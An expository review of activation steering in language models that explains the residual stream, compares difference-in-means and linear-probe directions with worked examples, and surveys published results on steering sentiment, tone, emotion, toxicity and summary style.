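# Steering the style and sentiment of language models through their internal representations: linear probes, low-rank adapters and sparse neurons

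## What it means to steer a model from the inside

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. The prompt and the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers learned in training, stay the same. Someone can add a vector, an ordered list of numbers, to the model's internal state partway through the computation to make the text warmer or more formal. The model then uses the changed state for the rest of the computation.

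*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates steering on the hostile prompt "I hate you because". The unmodified model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". When the researchers added a vector computed from the words "Love" and "Hate", the model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

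Adding a vector to the model's activations is the simplest method. Researchers also adjust the model's own neurons or train small adapters that modify its weights or activations. They can also train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split activations into parts that they can turn up or down. All of these methods change the computation that turns the prompt into the next word.

### From tokens to activations

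Nearly all large language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation in the order it runs. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and starts by looking up the embeddings of the tokens in the text. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks the next token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

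An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. Many papers call it a "representation" or "hidden state". The list has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 1,600 in the largest, GPT-2-XL. In large models, it can have tens of thousands.

Steering by addition fits transformers well because their layers work by addition too. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result:

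activation after the layer = activation before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Each token has its own stream, which at any depth equals the token's embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions, a consequence that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. A vector added at layer 6 is therefore part of the input to every later layer.

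The attention output comes from attention heads that run in parallel. At a given token, a head computes positive weights, which sum to 1, for that token and each earlier one. The head then multiplies each of those tokens' vectors by a matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds it to the stream of the current token. Heads are the only components that move information from one token to another. In "not good", for instance, a head can add information about "not" to the stream at "good", where later layers can use it.

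The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) processes each token separately. Its output comes from hidden units called MLP neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as there are numbers in the stream. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function to get a single value n, and adds n times a fixed vector w, called its output vector, to the stream. Only n changes from token to token, so a neuron always moves the stream along the same line, by a larger or smaller amount.

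Modern models rescale the vector before each of these blocks. The older method subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Llama 2 and many later models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. This rescaling matters when someone adds large vectors.

Each activation at a layer is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. Researchers call this activation space or latent space. "Latent" means hidden, since a user sees the tokens that go in and come out but not the vectors in between. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So there is little reason to expect any single number in the stream to mean anything on its own, and most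 steering methods look for directions that mix many numbers. In an MLP, however, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which breaks the symmetry and makes a single neuron more likely to have a meaning of its own.

### The steering equation

The basic intervention is one line:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some token and layer, v is a fixed direction called the steering vector, and α is the strength. Software runs the model up to the chosen layer, replaces h with h', and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The vector v usually comes from comparing activations on contrasting examples, such as cheerful and gloomy sentences.

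Suppose the stream had only four numbers, with

h = (1, 2, 0, −1), v = (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), α = 5.

Then αv = (0, 3, 4, 0) and h' = (1, 5, 4, −1). We find an activation's component along v by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. This component is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2 before steering and 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 afterwards. It rises by exactly 5 because v has length 1. The activation's length also grows, from √6 ≈ 2.4 to √43 ≈ 6.6.

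The first number in h is 1 both before and after steering, but the next block divides its input vector by that vector's root mean square. This turns the 1 into 0.82 in the original vector and 0.30 in the steered one. A strong push in one direction therefore shrinks everything else that the block receives, including whatever the model had computed about the subject of the sentence.

An α of zero gives back the original model, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. Values of α from different papers are hard to compare because not everyone scales v to length 1. Turner and colleagues multiply a raw difference between two activations and say their coefficient typically stays below 15. Multiplying a vector of length 1 by 15 could steer the model much less. Researchers also differ on where to add the vector. Turner and colleagues use one layer and only some token positions, whereas *The Effectiveness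 of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding a separate vector at every layer.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model represents concepts such as sentiment and truthfulness as directions in its activation space. If this holds for a given concept, adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations should make the model's writing reflect that concept more strongly.

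### How it differs from prompting and finetuning

Ostermann and colleagues separate the three approaches by what each one changes. Prompting changes the input, finetuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations. An instruction such as "answer cheerfully" also alters activations, but only through its words, which the model processes along with the rest of the prompt. A user can reword the instruction but cannot directly adjust the strength of its effect. Finetuning requires further training on examples of the desired text and affects every input until someone restores the old weights, whereas a steering vector can be turned on for one sentence and off for the next.

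The main practical appeal of steering is that it takes few resources. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), it usually needs less data than finetuning, takes little compute to apply, and can be combined with prompting. But it requires access to the model's activations, so people who can reach a model only through a service that returns text can't use it. Ostermann and colleagues, who graded the approaches from published results, rate vectors made from differences well on data efficiency and reversibility. They rate the evidence as mixed on whether the effects generalise to new settings and whether several vectors work together.

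The distinction between steering and finetuning is less sharp than the threefold scheme suggests. Adding the same αv at every token amounts to giving a layer a new constant term, and Turner and colleagues describe their vectors as "virtual bias terms". Saving that constant into the model would edit its weights.

### What counts as a change of style or sentiment

The vocabulary here comes from text style transfer, an older field in which a program rewrites a text in another style. Mukherjee and Dušek (2024), in *Text Style Transfer*, define style as the manner in which a text expresses its meaning and content as its subject matter. Two of their examples change the manner but keep the facts. "Shut up! the video is starting!" becomes "Please be quiet, the video will begin shortly," and "The kid is freaking out" becomes "That child is distressed."

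Their sentiment example, by contrast, changes "The food is tasteless" to "The food is delicious," which gives anyone choosing a restaurant a different message. *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) distinguishes details from meaning. By that distinction, sentiment transfer keeps most of the details but changes the meaning. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) notes that style has no agreed definition, and argues that an attribute should not be a goal for style transfer if it cannot be changed without losing content.

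The objection is strong against anyone who claims to rewrite a review's sentiment while preserving its meaning, but most steering research needs only a weaker claim. Here, style control means changing how a text is written (its politeness, formality, diction or sentence structure) without changing its claims. Sentiment control means changing the feeling or evaluation a text expresses while keeping its subject. For example, steering a paragraph about a restaurant toward gloom succeeds if the result is a gloomy paragraph about the same restaurant, but not if it is about the flu, because that changes the content.

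Researchers measure whether the output has the target style, how much of the content it preserves, and how fluent it is. In a rewriting task, they can compare the output with the source. When a model continues a prompt freely, there is no source text, so they can only check that the continuation stays relevant. Mukherjee and Dušek report that content scores tend to fall as style accuracy rises, because a writer's subject influences the choice of words.

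Style also has many parts. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026), which studies how to imitate a particular writer, divides style into tone, diction, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface features. For each aspect, a model paraphrases the writer's text with that aspect reversed, and subtracting one version's activations from the other's gives a direction. Their shared content should largely cancel in the subtraction. This worked well for tone and diction, but structure and perspective were harder to isolate because changing them tended to change other aspects too.

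### Early history

The idea of moving through a latent space came from image generation, where researchers found they could change a facial expression by shifting a hidden vector along a straight line. In language, Ostermann and colleagues point to the "sentiment neuron" that Radford and others discovered in 2017. By fixing the value of this single unit, Radford and others could make a model write positive or negative text.

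Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, brought the approach to transformers. They trained a one-layer classifier to recognise sentiment in the activations of a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For each new token, they adjusted the model's stored attention vectors for earlier tokens, taking three to ten small steps in the direction that would make the classifier's target more probable. A second term in the objective kept the predictions close to those of the original model. Generation was slow because the method computed a new change for each token instead of using a fixed steering vector.

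Human raters found the target sentiment in 19.3% of the unmodified model's texts and 39.6% of the altered ones, while average fluency dropped from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. Generating several altered texts and keeping the one the classifier scored highest raised the share to 73.7%, with fluency at 3.29. The same selection applied to unaltered texts reached 41.5%, so altering the activations alone did no better than selecting from ordinary samples, and the largest gain came from combining the two. Steering could also change the topic. When steered toward negative sentiment, the model continued the opening "The chicken" with a passage on the chickenpox epidemic and the coming flu season.

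Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether adding a fixed vector inside a frozen language model could make it produce a chosen sentence. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and adjusted a random vector by gradient descent toward that goal. When they added the vector at layer 6 or 7, the output scored above 99 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which 100 is an exact match. The score was 34 when they added the vector to the embeddings and under 7 when they added it just before the output.

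They then averaged these vectors separately for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, took the difference between the two averages, and added multiples of it to the vector of a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" did not change at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" became a repetitive loop about bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. They noted that such repetition was common at high strengths.

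Turner and colleagues removed the optimisation. Their method, activation addition, runs the model once on each of two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other at a single layer. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it at the same layer when the model processes the user's prompt. In GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings raised the share of continuations with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer, the sixth. This shows control of topic, which is easier to verify by counting words than a change of tone. The method was easy to adopt because it needed little computation. Two short runs of the model produced a vector that could be used with any prompt, whereas the 2019 method computed gradients at every token and the 2022 method ran an optimisation for every sentence.

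## Finding a direction: linear probes and differences in means

The vector v in the steering equation h' = h + αv usually comes from two contrasting sets of texts, such as positive and negative restaurant reviews. The researcher runs the model on every text and records the activation at one layer, often at the last token. This gives two groups of activation vectors, from which the researcher computes a single direction, v.

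### Three ways to compute a direction

The simplest choice is the difference in means. If μ₊ is the average activation on the positive reviews and μ₋ the average on the negative ones, then

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Computing a difference in means requires no training, and the subtraction removes whatever the two sets of activations share on average. The result does not depend on how widely the activations spread around each average.

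A linear probe takes that spread into account. It is a classifier with a weight vector w and a constant b, and it estimates the probability p that a text is positive from the text's activation:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise a loss over N labelled examples, where the label y is 1 for positive texts and 0 for negative ones:

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (c/2)‖w‖²

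The sum is the binary cross-entropy, which is largest for confident mistakes. A positive text adds 0.11 to it if the probe gives a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives 0.1. The last term penalises long weight vectors, because an activation has thousands of numbers, often more than there are examples, and a probe can therefore fit its training texts by coincidence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) uses this loss and chooses the penalty c by testing on held-out examples. To steer with a probe, researchers usually divide w by its length and use the result as v.

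AUROC is a common measure of how well a direction separates the two classes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, so it needs few or no labels. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, applies PCA to activations from texts that contain the target concept. It also tests a variant called linear artificial tomography, which pairs activations at random, scales each pair's difference to length 1, and takes the first principal component of the differences.

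The largest variation in a dataset may be unrelated to the property of interest. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, examines how Llama 2 models represent true and false statements. When the statements in a dataset were similar in structure and subject, the first two principal components separated true from false. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so one still needs a few labelled examples to tell which end is positive.

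### Why the best classifier points elsewhere

Suppose the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, with different means but the same covariance matrix Σ. This matrix records how much each number varies within a class and how strongly pairs of numbers vary together. The best possible classifier compares how probable an activation is under each class. Because the classes share Σ, the squared terms cancel in the logarithm of that ratio and leave

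log [P(h | positive) / P(h | negative)] = (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

The best weight vector is therefore w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), the formula used in linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark prove that, under these assumptions, logistic regression finds the same direction with unlimited data. This direction matches the difference in means only in special cases, such as when all the numbers vary equally and independently.

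Take activations with just two numbers, where

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], μ₊ − μ₋ = (1, 0)

The first number is higher by 1 on average in positive reviews. The second has the same average in both classes; imagine that it tracks how formal the review is. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8. Then

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]

Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (2.78, −2.22)

The classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.78, −0.62). Its cosine with the difference in means is 0.78, so the angle between them is about 39 degrees.

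The classifier gives the second number a negative weight even though that number does not predict sentiment by itself. A high first number could mean that the review is positive, or just that both numbers are high in this text. Subtracting part of the second number removes much of that ambiguity. Along the difference in means, the class averages are 1 apart with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Along the classifier's direction, they are 0.78 apart, but the standard deviation falls to 0.47 and the AUROC rises to 0.88.

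The same correction is unhelpful for steering. With α = 2, adding the difference in means moves an activation from (0, 0) to (2, 0), while adding the classifier's direction moves it to (1.56, −1.25). The classifier's direction raises the first number less and lowers the second, even though positive and negative reviews do not differ in the second number. If later layers use the second number for formality, the text becomes more casual as well as more positive. The new activation is also unusual, because the two numbers normally rise and fall together.

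A researcher who used the probe to check the result would be misled. The probe's score rises fastest along its own direction, w, so a shift along w looks more effective than a shift of the same length along the difference in means, regardless of how each affects the text.

Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance Σ recovers the direction of the difference in means. In this example, multiplying Σ by (0.78, −0.62) gives (0.28, 0). Statisticians working on brain imaging described this relationship in 2014 and called the product the "activation pattern".

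Mehrafarin and Konstas measured these directions for 150 probes in two language models. Each probe predicts whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run without that reasoning would produce the right answer. The activation pattern and the difference in means were almost identical, with a median cosine of 0.99. The probe's weights had a median cosine with the pattern of 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, a far wider angle than in the two-number example. The weights also changed more when the researchers retrained the probes on different subsets of the questions.

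Even for a single dataset and layer, the direction of a probe depends partly on the penalty c. When c is very large, w stays close to zero and every p stays close to one half, so with equally many positive and negative examples, the loss pushes w along μ₊ − μ₋. A weak penalty lets w tilt away from that direction to use correlations.

### From reading a property to changing it

The usual case for steering with a probe runs as follows:

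1. A linear probe predicts the property from this layer's activations, on new texts.
2. The activations at this layer therefore contain information about the property.
3. Later layers use that information, along the probe's direction, to compute the next word.
4. Adding the probe's direction will therefore change the property in the output.

A probe's high measured accuracy shows that the activations contain information about a property if the probe isn't relying on a clue that merely accompanies that property. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked for such clues in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, where they used probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would obey its system prompt or its user when the two conflicted. Their best probe reached 97% balanced accuracy, but a classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the styles of the two instructions reached 80%.

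The flaw in the argument is the claim that later layers use the probe's direction. Training the probe uses only activations and labels, so the result doesn't depend on what later layers do with those activations. Those layers might respond to the property along a different direction, or they might not use what the probe picks up.

Marks and Tegmark found early evidence that the best direction for steering a model can differ from the one a linear probe finds. They computed directions from true and false statements about cities, then added them to the model's activations while it judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident that false statements were true as it was for true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the direction from a logistic regression probe scored 0.13 and the difference in means scored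 0.77, although the two classified statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, and the probe's direction was better at making the model treat true statements as false.

This comparison was not quite even. The researchers scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would give that statement the same score on the vector's own probe as the average true one. This makes a probe's vector shorter the further its direction is from the difference in means, so its weaker effect may be partly due to its length.

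Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed that problem. They adjusted the strength of every direction until it disturbed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. They also tested a whole range of directions between the two extremes:

v(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to that of the best classifier, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, classification of truthfulness and sentiment was best when λ was around the average variance of the activations, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, steering worked best with a direction closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, steering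 with the direction near the classification peak had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference in means.

Sentiment looked like an exception when the directions were computed from different text than the steering prompts. Each prompt was the first 24 words of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the researchers measured the odds of positive against negative words coming next. With directions computed from longer excerpts without the closing phrase, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction in between did 27 to 56% better. When the researchers computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, this advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third. The direction at the average variance then had 22 to 54% of the effect of the difference in means. This is good evidence about the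 next word, but the experiment did not test whether whole passages became more positive.

Sadeghi and Becker predicted much of the pattern by assuming that a push changes the output only through its component along the difference in means. Across the range of directions, the predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00. The same gap appears over the 500 concepts in AxBench. Probes detected concepts about as well as the difference in means did (AUROC 0.940 against 0.942), but Wu and colleagues scored their steering at 0.098 out of 2, against 0.239 for the difference in means.

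Some probe directions do steer models. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B follow its system prompt in four conflicts over format and style, such as bulleted against numbered lists and past against present tense. Counting only coherent responses, the model did so 13.2% of the time without steering. The direction Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which separated the outcomes best, raised this to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four logistic regression probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%. None of the four worked nearly as well alone, plausibly because each probe tilts in a way specific to its conflict and averaging partly cancels these tilts. The experiment did not test steering with the difference in means, so it does not show whether the averaged probes were the best option.

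Switching to the difference in means does not help if later layers do not use the information. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that a nonlinear probe can detect but whose directions do not align with the matrix that turns the final activation into word scores. Steering with the difference in means had no effect on these concepts. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, found essentially no correlation (−0.002) between the probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on it.

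### Two probes with the same fit

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) studies a larger model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, because it is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Yap ran it as an agent that could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user for help.

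One of the probes predicted whether a prompt called for eagerness to use tools, and another predicted whether it called for taking risks. Both were linear regressions on sparse autoencoder features from layer 21, and Yap converted them back into directions in activation space. They fitted almost equally well, with an R² (the share of variation in the labels that a probe explains) of 0.792 for tool use and 0.795 for risk. Their weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.017.

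Adding the tool-use direction at a strength of 3 raised the average number of tool calls per scenario from 1.34 to 4.26, and 88% of those calls were web searches. Excluding questions to the user, the increase was 0.39 standard deviations. The risk direction produced no increase by that measure. At the risk direction's best setting, the model made no tool calls in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering.

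Yap overstates the case in calling the risk direction "causally inert", because steering along it reduced questions to the user by about half a standard deviation. At a strength of 2, it also raised the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files, the study's own measure of risk-taking, by 0.40 standard deviations, although this result misses the study's threshold after correction for the number of tests. The near-zero cosine is also unsurprising, since the probes predict different traits and most pairs of directions in a 2,048-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

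In this comparison, R² was a poor guide to steering. The probe for deference to the user had a lower R² of 0.737, yet steering along its direction raised tool calls other than questions by 0.80 standard deviations. These estimates are rough, with only 50 scenarios per setting. Yap did not test the difference in means, so the risk probe may have failed because it tilted away from a useful direction or because the model does not use information about risk at layer 21.

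### Steering with a probe and a strength for each input

Probe directions work in Generation with Concept Activation Vector (GCAV), a method from *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers write roughly 100 pairs of prompts that ask a model for text with and without a concept, such as polite and insulting comments. They train a logistic regression probe on the activations at each layer and use v = w/‖w‖ as the steering direction, where w is the probe's weight vector.

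The method then calculates a separate strength for each input. To add a concept, it looks for the smallest push that raises the probe's probability to a target p₀. Moving the activation by αv raises w·h + b by α‖w‖, so the answer is

α = (s₀ − b − w·h) / ‖w‖, where s₀ = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

If the probability already meets the target, α is zero. Suppose ‖w‖ = 2 and the target is 0.9, which makes s₀ about 2.2. An input with w·h + b = −1 has a probability of 0.27, so α is about 1.6. An input with w·h + b = 1 has a probability of 0.73, so α is about 0.6. When the goal is to remove a concept, the same formula gives a negative α whenever the probability is above a chosen limit.

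For sentiment, Zhang and colleagues used GCAV to make Llama-2-7b-chat continue the openings of 1,000 negative film reviews in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier judged 55.7% of the continuations successful, compared with 52.8% for prompting alone and 42.4% for activation addition, the method of Turner and colleagues. Reaching 55.7% required filtering the training prompts to keep those whose responses had the intended sentiment. Without the filter, GCAV reached 50.1%, below prompting. Its text was also less predictable to another language model than the prompted text, a rough sign of lower fluency.

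The results for toxicity were stronger. On 1,000 highly toxic prompts, GCAV cut the average toxicity score of the chat model's responses from 0.181 to 0.088. Activation addition lowered it to 0.162, and an instruction to avoid toxic language raised it slightly. The evidence for formality is mostly examples. When prompted to introduce a building, the model steered toward informality wrote about a bright yellow "Sunny Skies Building" and added giggles and winks.

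GCAV can also steer several concepts at once by solving for their strengths together, with a target probability for each concept. As Zhang and colleagues strengthened a sports direction, the text became more about sports while formality and sentiment stayed fairly stable. With activation addition, strengthening the sports vector barely changed the topic but shifted formality and sentiment.

They use probe accuracy to choose which layers to steer, and in their sentiment test, steering success roughly followed accuracy across layers. But this does not always hold. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), which steers speech recognition models, the correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and its steering benefit was 0.64 in one setting and almost exactly zero in another.

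GCAV shows that a probe's direction can be good enough for controlling sentiment and toxicity, but not that it is the best direction. The only other steering method in the comparison was activation addition, which applies a fixed strength. GCAV's advantage could therefore come from its larger set of examples or from adjusting the strength, although the calculated strengths correlated only weakly with the toxicity of the prompts (0.15 to 0.23). Testing the direction itself would require a comparison with the difference in means of the same activations, with the strength set for each input in the same way.

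## Steering sentiment and style with contrasting examples

Researchers who steer sentiment or style usually start with the difference in means, a vector computed by subtracting the model's average activation on one set of examples from its average on a contrasting set. How well the vector works depends largely on what else differs between the two sets, and on where in the model researchers record activations and add the vector.

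### Building a sentiment vector

Researchers build a sentiment vector by taking the difference between a layer's mean activations on positive and negative texts. They then add a multiple of this vector to the same layer's activations at every token the model generates. They try several multiples and keep one that changes the sentiment while leaving the text fluent.

Ideally, each positive text has a negative partner on the same subject. For *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) had a language model write pairs of sentences with parallel structure on 20 subjects, from food to law. Adding more pairs beyond 100 barely changed the direction of their vector. For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) built each pair from one neutral event, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. They gave the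 event a good and a bad outcome, written in the same tone for the same readers. The casual version of the bad outcome begins "We got a confusing message about the time change on Monday".

Pairing helps because both sets then cover the same subjects in similar sentences, so subject and sentence structure largely cancel in the subtraction. It does not change the arithmetic, since the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages.

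When the contrasting texts are not paired, subtracting one set from the other can leave differences in topic as well as sentiment. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, computed a sentiment vector from positive and negative Yelp restaurant reviews and used it to steer Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA. Asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the model described a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and varied dinners. Perhaps satisfied customers write more about the food than dissatisfied ones do, in which case the subtraction would not remove that topic.

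Braun and colleagues recorded activations at the last token, which can draw on the whole text through attention. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, argue that the last token is enough only when the pairs match closely. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give more complex or simpler explanations and had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty from 1 to 10. Vectors from the last token produced average ratings of 5.37 when steering toward complexity and 4.18 toward simplicity. The same method produced 8.00 and 2.85 when they averaged activations over the tokens instead.

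Steering usually works best in the middle and late layers. Wang and colleagues tried different blocks of consecutive layers in the same 28-layer model and got the strongest control from roughly layers 18 to 23. Steering in the first ten layers had less effect and sometimes damaged the output. Konen and colleagues chose layers 18 to 20 of Alpaca-7B after a small trial, and found that sentiment was also easiest to classify there.

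Steering with the same strength at every token is often good enough. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) list sentiment and style among the tasks where a fixed strength works. But a fixed strength pushes the whole text the same way. They trained a second vector that calculates the strength from each activation, and used it to steer the sentiment of two fields in opposite directions within one structured output from Llama-3.1-8B.

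### How much of sentiment lies along one direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) presented early evidence for a single sentiment direction. They made short film reviews by filling the blanks in "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with either two positive words or two negative words. They computed a direction from the adjectives' activations in five ways, including the difference in means, a logistic regression probe and PCA.

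In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, these directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and about 0.02 or less with a random direction. The similarity between the probe and the difference in means was 0.99, so the gap between them in larger models and more varied texts does not always appear.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether a model uses the direction by taking two reviews of opposite sentiment and swapping only the component of their activations along it. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia, swapping along the difference in means reversed the predicted sentiment for 82% of the template reviews but only 17% of the phrases from real film reviews. A direction trained to make the swap work reversed it for 100% of the template reviews and 54% of the real phrases, while a random direction reversed it for less than 1% of either.

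Removing the trained sentiment direction from every token and layer of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia reduced its accuracy from 100% to 62% on reviews it had previously classified correctly. Guessing would give about 50%. Removing the direction only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%. Commas have no sentiment of their own, but the model had gathered the sentiment of the preceding words there. This may help explain why the last token of a sentence, often a full stop, can be a good place to record the sentence's sentiment.

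So the direction matters to these models, but it doesn't capture everything they represent about sentiment. Tigges and colleagues suspected that it might split into more specific directions. Du and colleagues measured what it leaves out in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average difference between good and bad outcomes pointed almost the same way for new events as for the training events, with median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. But this shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference between a typical pair of outcomes. Part of the rest varied systematically with the text's tone and intended audience.

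They then steered tone separately from sentiment. For each tone, they computed its average difference from all four tones in the study, removed the component along the sentiment direction, and added the result at layer 20 of Llama. They prompted the model for a sentence in one tone while steering it toward the opposite one, such as casual instead of formal.

GPT-4o judged the target tone stronger in the steered sentences than in unsteered sentences or sentences steered with three control vectors in 92.8% of 608 comparisons. The steered sentences kept the requested good or bad outcome in 150 of 152 cases. The added vector was about three quarters as long as the activation, so weak steering does not explain why the outcomes were preserved. Tone and sentiment can therefore be controlled separately, at least in single sentences.

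### Emotions and writing style

Konen and colleagues extended the method to styles with no natural opposite. To get a vector for joy, they subtracted the average activation for the other emotions from the average for joy. They computed vectors for six emotions from labelled Reddit comments, and a writing-style vector from passages of Shakespeare and their modern translations.

The emotion and sentiment vectors were tested on 50 factual prompts, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 that invited a personal or descriptive answer. According to automatic classifiers, steering clearly shifted the answers to the second group but hardly affected answers to the factual prompts, which left little room for sentiment. Adding an instruction to answer positively barely affected sentiment, but instructions naming an emotion worked much better. The evidence for Shakespearean style consists of examples.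 At a steering strength of 1.6, the model defined happiness as a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow".

A follow-up by the same group, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, asked 190 people to rate emotions from 0 to 7 in texts from a version of Llama 3 8B, steered at strengths from 0 to 0.35. Between the lowest and highest strengths, perceived disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 and fear from 0.85 to 4.80. Sadness and anger rose by a little over 2 points each. Joy started at 2.57, peaked at 4.63 and fell to 3.83 at the highest strength. Surprise fell slightly, from 1.47 to 1.18.

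The number of training examples does not explain these differences. The researchers had fewer than 900 comments each for disgust and fear but 5,839 for surprise. The study also shows a risk of relying on automatic scores. Readers perceived a clear rise in anger, but the emotion classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored much of the steered text as disgust instead.

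### Steering summaries

Summarising is a harder test than answering an open question, because the model must change how it writes while staying faithful to a source. Braun and colleagues tested 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They steered sentiment, toxicity, readability and focus on a given topic, typically using 250 documents per setting and steering strengths from −5 to 5.

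For a 1-billion-parameter Llama on news articles, average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 was −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at a steering strength of α = 1 and 0.79 at α = 2. Prompting the model to emphasise positive outcomes produced 0.27, slightly better than steering at α = 1, although the paper describes steering at this strength as matching or exceeding prompting.

The topic score rose from 0.14 to 0.16 with either prompting or steering at α = 1, and to 0.25 with steering at α = 2. To measure readability, another model estimated the US school grade needed to read each summary. Steering at α = 1 lowered the grade from 12.6 to 10.2, and asking for simple language lowered it to 10.4. Asking for complex language raised it to 15.2, more than steering did at α = −1 or α = −2. In larger models, prompting and steering gave similar control overall.

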